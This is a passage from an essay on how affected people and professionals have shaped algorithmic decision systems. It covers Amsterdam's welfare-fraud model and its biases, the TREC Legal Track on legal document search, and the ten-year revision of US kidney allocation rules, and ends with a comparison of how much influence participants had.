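| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse on the second measure and non-Dutch applicants worse on the other three. The city chose the third measure, which it called the false positive share, to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups.

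That aim is defensible, but achieving it would not have treated innocent people equally. Dividing the third row by the fourth shows that 53 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of the non-Dutch ones had nothing to investigate. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch figure in the third row to 13.70 per cent, the model would still have flagged 34 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong, compared with 26 per cent of the Dutch ones. Welfare recipients could have debated which of these gaps mattered more without understanding the model's curves.

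However, the Council had withdrawn before the bias came to light. When analysts ran the first model in May 2022, it was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14 per cent more often than women.

The city responded by reweighting the training data. It gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less among past cases that had deserved investigation, and did the reverse among cases that had not. This made the retrained model less likely to treat facts common among non-Western applicants as signs of error, and in tests the gap between the two groups almost vanished. The city did not try to correct other gaps, and the one between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could be fair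 to migrants as a group and still discriminate against migrant women.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the new model. This time it was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others. It also flagged more people for investigation than before and was hardly better than the caseworkers at finding real problems. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have fixed the excess flags but finds the reversed bias harder to explain. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city puts the cost at roughly 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for Deloitte.

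Because the model was readable, the journalists could invent an applicant and follow how it scored her. But gender was not an input, so the model's curves could not show that it would wrongly flag women more often. The city learned this by counting mistakes on live applications. The City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the Dutch register of algorithms, lists the program as out of use. But its text, last changed in September 2025, still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. A lawyer who relied on that entry would not know about the pilot's results.

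Stopping the pilot did not make the process fair either. Caseworkers took over again, and the city's own tests had found that caseworkers wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals more often. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council says its members had always called the old process discriminatory. They would have preferred the city to work on the cost of living, the endless paperwork and its distrust of claimants, but nobody had asked them which problem to solve.

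### A mock lawsuit for search software

Lawyers had much more control over the TREC Legal Track, a series of experiments with document-search software that ran from 2006 to 2011. At TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference run by the US standards agency NIST, research teams test their search methods on the same material. *An Uncommon Task* (Delgado, Barocas and Levy, 2022) reconstructs the history of the Legal Track from 102 documents and seven interviews with its coordinators.

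During discovery in American civil cases, each side must hand over the relevant documents that the other requests. When the government sued the tobacco company Philip Morris, 25 archivists and lawyers spent six months reviewing 200,000 White House emails that contained certain keywords. They had no time to look at the other 19.8 million records. Jason Baron, a lawyer who directed litigation at the National Archives, wanted a better way to search than keywords and a way to test whether it worked, so he took the problem to computer scientists.

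For the tests, lawyers wrote complaints for imaginary lawsuits and drew up requests for documents, and the research teams searched for those documents among seven million real ones from tobacco litigation. One request covered everything about getting tobacco products into films and television shows. From 2008 an experienced litigator, the "Topic Authority", played the senior lawyer who had hired the team. The teams could ask this lawyer what counted as relevant, and the lawyer made the final decisions about relevance in the sample documents that determined their scores.

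The teams needed this help because relevance in a lawsuit depends on legal strategy and can change as new facts emerge. The litigators complained that some teams had no systematic plan for defining relevance, or asked questions that clarified nothing. Some teams later blamed their poor results on having seldom consulted their Topic Authority.

Two measures, *precision* and *recall*, gave the lawyers and computer scientists a common language. Suppose a million documents include 10,000 relevant ones, and a program returns 8,000 documents, of which 6,000 are relevant. Its precision is 6,000 out of 8,000, or 75 per cent, and its recall is 6,000 out of 10,000, or 60 per cent. Low precision wastes the time of the lawyers who read the results, but low recall is worse because a litigant has to produce all the relevant documents, whereas someone searching the internet is often happy with a few.

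Recall is also harder to measure, since nobody knows where the 4,000 missing documents are. In other TREC experiments, people assessed only documents that at least one team had found. If every team had missed the same 4,000, the program's measured recall would have been perfect. The Legal Track's organisers therefore had people check a sample of the documents that every team had discarded. If a random sample of 2,480 from the 992,000 discarded documents includes 10 relevant ones, the 992,000 probably include about 4,000.

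The lawyers serving as Topic Authorities also found "flagrant errors" in the labels that law students and professional reviewers had first given the documents. Manual review was evidently not the perfect standard that many lawyers had assumed. A later article used results from 2008 and 2009 to argue that software could do better, and lawyers first used such software in a civil case in 2012.

In 2011 Andrew Peck, a federal judge in New York, said he might be less interested in "the science behind the 'black box'" than in high recall and precision. This is reasonable for document search, because a lawyer can open a discarded document and see whether it was relevant. A bank cannot check in the same way whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. Even in document search, a recall of 90 per cent means that the search misses a tenth of the relevant documents, which may include the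 email that would have decided a litigant's case.

Delgado and colleagues give several reasons why the collaboration worked. The simulation taught each profession how the other worked. The organisers made the task more realistic every year rather than simplifying it. Lawyers had brought the problem, and they had about as much prestige as the computer scientists. The legal profession already had rules on what a proper search requires, so nobody had to invent a standard of success. Few communities have these advantages, or the years of expert time that the work took. Nobody took part specifically on behalf of ordinary plaintiffs and defendants, who can lose a case because of missing documents.

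The evidence has the same gap. The interviews were with coordinators, and Delgado had worked for a company that entered a team. The research is convincing about how lawyers shaped the tests, but it does not measure whether litigants got fairer results.

### Tools that lawyers can question as they work

A lawyer who buys search software for a real case lacks the Topic Authority's power to criticise its makers. Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan, in *Shaping Our Tools*, want the software itself to give her some of that power. They call this contestability, meaning that a professional can challenge a prediction while working with it. It differs from an affected person's ability to have a decision overturned.

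Kluttz and colleagues argue that specialists could read and correct the rules of older expert systems, but often can't do the same with rules that come from what they call "design by data". Explanations only partly make up for this. They are mostly fixed messages, and an explanation of a model with 500 inputs has to leave nearly all of them out. In the research they cite, explanations sometimes improved people's decisions and sometimes made them worse. Appeals and lawsuits are expensive and come after the harm.

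They would rather have the lawyer and the program correct each other as they work. A lawyer reviewing documents might ask why the program marked a memo as irrelevant, see which words led to that prediction, change something to see what happens, and record her disagreement so that the program can learn from it. She would also set the threshold herself, because a lawyer should decide how much irrelevant reading a client pays for to avoid missing something.

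American law already encourages some professionals to stay alert. Certain medical software is not regulated as a medical device if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In a 1981 case about a misleading flight chart, an appeals court refused to excuse pilots who had relied on the chart's graphics and ignored the words and figures beside them.

Kluttz and colleagues admit that contestable design is "a research agenda, not a suite of settled techniques". They mention LIME, a tool whose results depend on settings that somebody has to choose. A program that learns from users also risks learning their mistakes. The reviewers in the Legal Track made flagrant errors, which a program that learned from their corrections would have picked up.

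The proposal also first helps the person using the system, who at a bank would be the loan officer. The applicant would still depend on the officer to question the score.

### Ten years of argument about kidneys

Patients have formal power over the rules for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. Transplant candidates, recipients, donors and their relatives must hold at least a quarter of the seats on the board that approves the rules. A 1984 law required a national computer system to match organs with recipients. *Voices in the Code* (2022), a book by David Robinson, and his talk for the research institute Data & Society describe how the rules changed. The book's publisher, the Russell Sage Foundation, says that patients, surgeons, data scientists, officials and advocates worked on the new system between 2004 and 2014.

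People wrote these rules, although some of the inputs are statistical predictions, such as how long a kidney will last. The old version often gave a kidney with decades of life in it to an elderly patient, and a worn one to a young patient who would soon need another. The network that runs the system seriously considered three replacements:

1. The first would have given each kidney to the patient who stood to gain the most years of life. A simulation showed that the share of transplants going to people in their twenties would triple, while the share for people over 50 would fall by about half. At a public meeting in Dallas in 2007, Clive Grawe, a traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease, objected that this would punish people who had looked after themselves and so needed a transplant later in life. The network dropped the idea.

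2. The second would have given the best 20 per cent of kidneys to the youngest and healthiest patients and matched the rest by age. According to Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), the government argued that this broke the law against age discrimination.

3. The third, in force since December 2014, dropped age-matching for the other 80 per cent and went back mostly to waiting time.

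The new rules also changed how the network counts waiting time. Under the old rules, waiting time began when a patient joined the list, which favoured people with good access to doctors. Now it can begin when a patient starts dialysis. Suppose one patient began dialysis in January 2010 but joined the list in January 2013, while another did both in January 2011. In January 2015, the first patient would have two years of waiting time under the old rules and five under the new ones. The second would have four years under both, so the new rules move the first patient ahead. Robinson reports that the gap between racial groups in the monthly chance of a transplant narrowed greatly after 2014.

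Grawe's objection carried weight partly because everyone could see the simulation. A separate organisation, the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, ran such analyses and shared them, so patients did not need to hire their own statisticians. The participants also met in person for years. Robinson thinks the debate formed their opinions as much as it revealed them. In his account, people wore each other down until they could accept a compromise they had helped to make, though he does not claim that they reached a consensus.

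### What the kidney debate left out

The registry's figures showed that the zone where a patient lived affected her chance of getting a kidney more than any other factor that should have been irrelevant. Median waiting times in some groups of states were more than twice as long as in others. Robinson read thousands of pages from the ten-year process and found hardly any discussion of this geographic inequality. In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who needed a lung, sued because a lung from nearby New Jersey could go to a less urgent patient there. Within a week the network replaced its lung zones with circles around the donor hospital.

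Okada (2026) notes in *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* that the United States has since moved from fixed regions to sharing by distance. In Okada's mathematical model, sharing organs over a wide area wastes fewer of them, but treating all patients alike can draw so many organs from regions with plenty of donors that patients there end up worse off. The question of geography is as much a conflict of values as the question of age, and one lawsuit did more to settle it than ten years of meetings.

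Another fault was in the formula that hospitals used to estimate kidney function. Black Enterprise's *Restorative Justice Effort Addresses Long Delays In Kidney Transplants For Black Patients* (2026) explains that the formula made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were, so doctors often referred them for transplants too late. In 2023 the network required hospitals to claim back the waiting time these patients had lost. According to a study summarised in HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026), 21,119 candidates had received a median of 1.7 extra years of waiting time by June 2025. When the policy began, the transplant rate rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings for Black candidates and did not change significantly for others. It then declined slightly in both groups.

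The study compared the periods before and after the change, so it cannot rule out other causes, but a general improvement in transplant care would probably have helped everyone. Some patients want a court to decide who was responsible. *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* (Riley, 2026) reports that the organisation that runs the network wants their proposed class action dismissed, arguing that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated the scores. Patients who help write a ranking rule can still lose years if a hospital enters a wrong number.

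Patients' influence is also limited. The network was working on "continuous distribution", which would rank candidates by one combined score. *Modernization in Action*, from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, announces that the network will pause all new work on it. HRSA wants the network to deal first with allocation out of sequence. The Alliance's *Staying Compliant with OPTN Allocation Policy* (2025) defines this as offering or transplanting an organ in a way that departs from the computer's ranking and from the network's policy. In a letter published by the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), patient groups replied that the problem had largely resolved itself for lungs. They complained that the unanimous recommendations of the network's lung committee, which includes community representatives, "appear to have been overridden".

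Surgeons can also decline the organs that the system offers, and the rule that patients debated for ten years governs only the offers. ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026) reports that one large study found about a 16-fold difference between transplant centres in how quickly patients got a kidney, partly because some surgeons accept kidneys that others refuse.

### Participation in other projects

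These three cases are unusually well documented, which makes them poor evidence of what normally happens. Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, has compiled an atlas of 131 AI projects with some form of participation and recorded the stages at which people took part. A project can count at several stages:

| Stage | Projects |
|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 85 |
| Governance | 72 |
| Evaluation | 57 |
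| Data collection | 37 |
| Deployment | 33 |
| Design | 24 |
| Model training | 16 |
| Model development | 9 |

Participants were thus involved far more often in setting a project's aims or judging its results than in building the model. The aims matter more to most people than the mathematics, so this is not necessarily a failing. But developers' choices during training can change who suffers from a system's mistakes, as the reweighting in Amsterdam did.

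The atlas covers only a selection of projects. Mushkani searched mainly in English and German, and almost half the projects come from the United States, Britain and Canada. He also left out projects in which people had no documented way to influence decisions. That rule excludes much of what companies call consultation, so we can learn little from the atlas about how common real influence is.

*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared 56 guidance documents with commercial practice, using answers from 130 people who work on AI and interviews with ten of them. Of the 29 organisations that had issued the guidance, 26 hoped that participation would shift decision-making power to the people involved. Only 11 per cent of the practitioners gave this as a reason for involving people. Most wanted to understand what users needed so that the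 product would sell.

The refused loan applicant belongs to a group that Kallina and colleagues call affected non-users. Of the practitioners surveyed, 32 per cent said their system affected such people, but only 11 per cent had involved any. For the general public, the figures were 28 and 4 per cent. Outsiders mostly tested prototypes or tried out the interface, after the main decisions had been made. None of the ten interviewees had worked on a system whose developers had agreed its purpose with users or affected people. One had warned managers of serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that they cared only about bad press.

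The sample was small and mostly British and male. People who already favoured participation were probably more likely to take part, so the situation across the industry may be worse.

### What gave participants influence

| | Smart Check | Legal Track | Kidney allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Welfare recipients and their advocates | Litigators, judges and computer scientists | Patients, donors, doctors, officials and analysts |
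| When | Two years into the project | From the first proposal | Throughout the ten years |
| With what power | They could advise | They defined relevance and judged the results | They held board seats and could oppose drafts |
| What changed | The list of inputs | The task, the tests and lawyers' view of manual review | The ranking rule and the way of counting waiting time |

Amsterdam changed the model at its Council's request, which is more than many advisory panels achieve. But the Council could not reopen the question of whether to score welfare applicants. The lawyers in the Legal Track chose the problem themselves, and the kidney network abandoned two complete proposals after people objected.

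Much depended on what the organisers stood to lose. The Legal Track would have been pointless if the lawyers had left, because they would be using the software and defending it in court. Robinson thinks the transplant network needs public confidence because it relies on people donating organs. Amsterdam lost the Participation Council in 2022 and carried on. A bank would lose little if its panel of refused applicants resigned, unless the law gave weight to their agreement. Kallina and colleagues suggest a compulsory assessment at the start of every project, in which the developer would report how it had agreed the system's purpose with the people affected.

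Influence over a project does not guarantee a good result. The Amsterdam pilot confirmed the Council's fear of discrimination, but it did not prove that every such program must fail, and de Koning wanted about another year to improve this one. Participation alone did not produce the kidney rules either. Government lawyers helped defeat the second proposal, and it took a court case to remove the zones.

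None of the participants in the three cases read the workings of a deep network. Smart Check was designed to be readable, and people had written the kidney rules. The Legal Track ended before deep learning took off, and its lawyers judged each program by the documents it found. The Legal Track is the most useful precedent for a bank with an opaque network because its method does not require anyone to follow the calculations. A panel of applicants and loan officers could decide which mistakes matter most, invent difficult cases and examine a sample of refusals, though they would find it harder than the lawyers did to tell which results were wrong.
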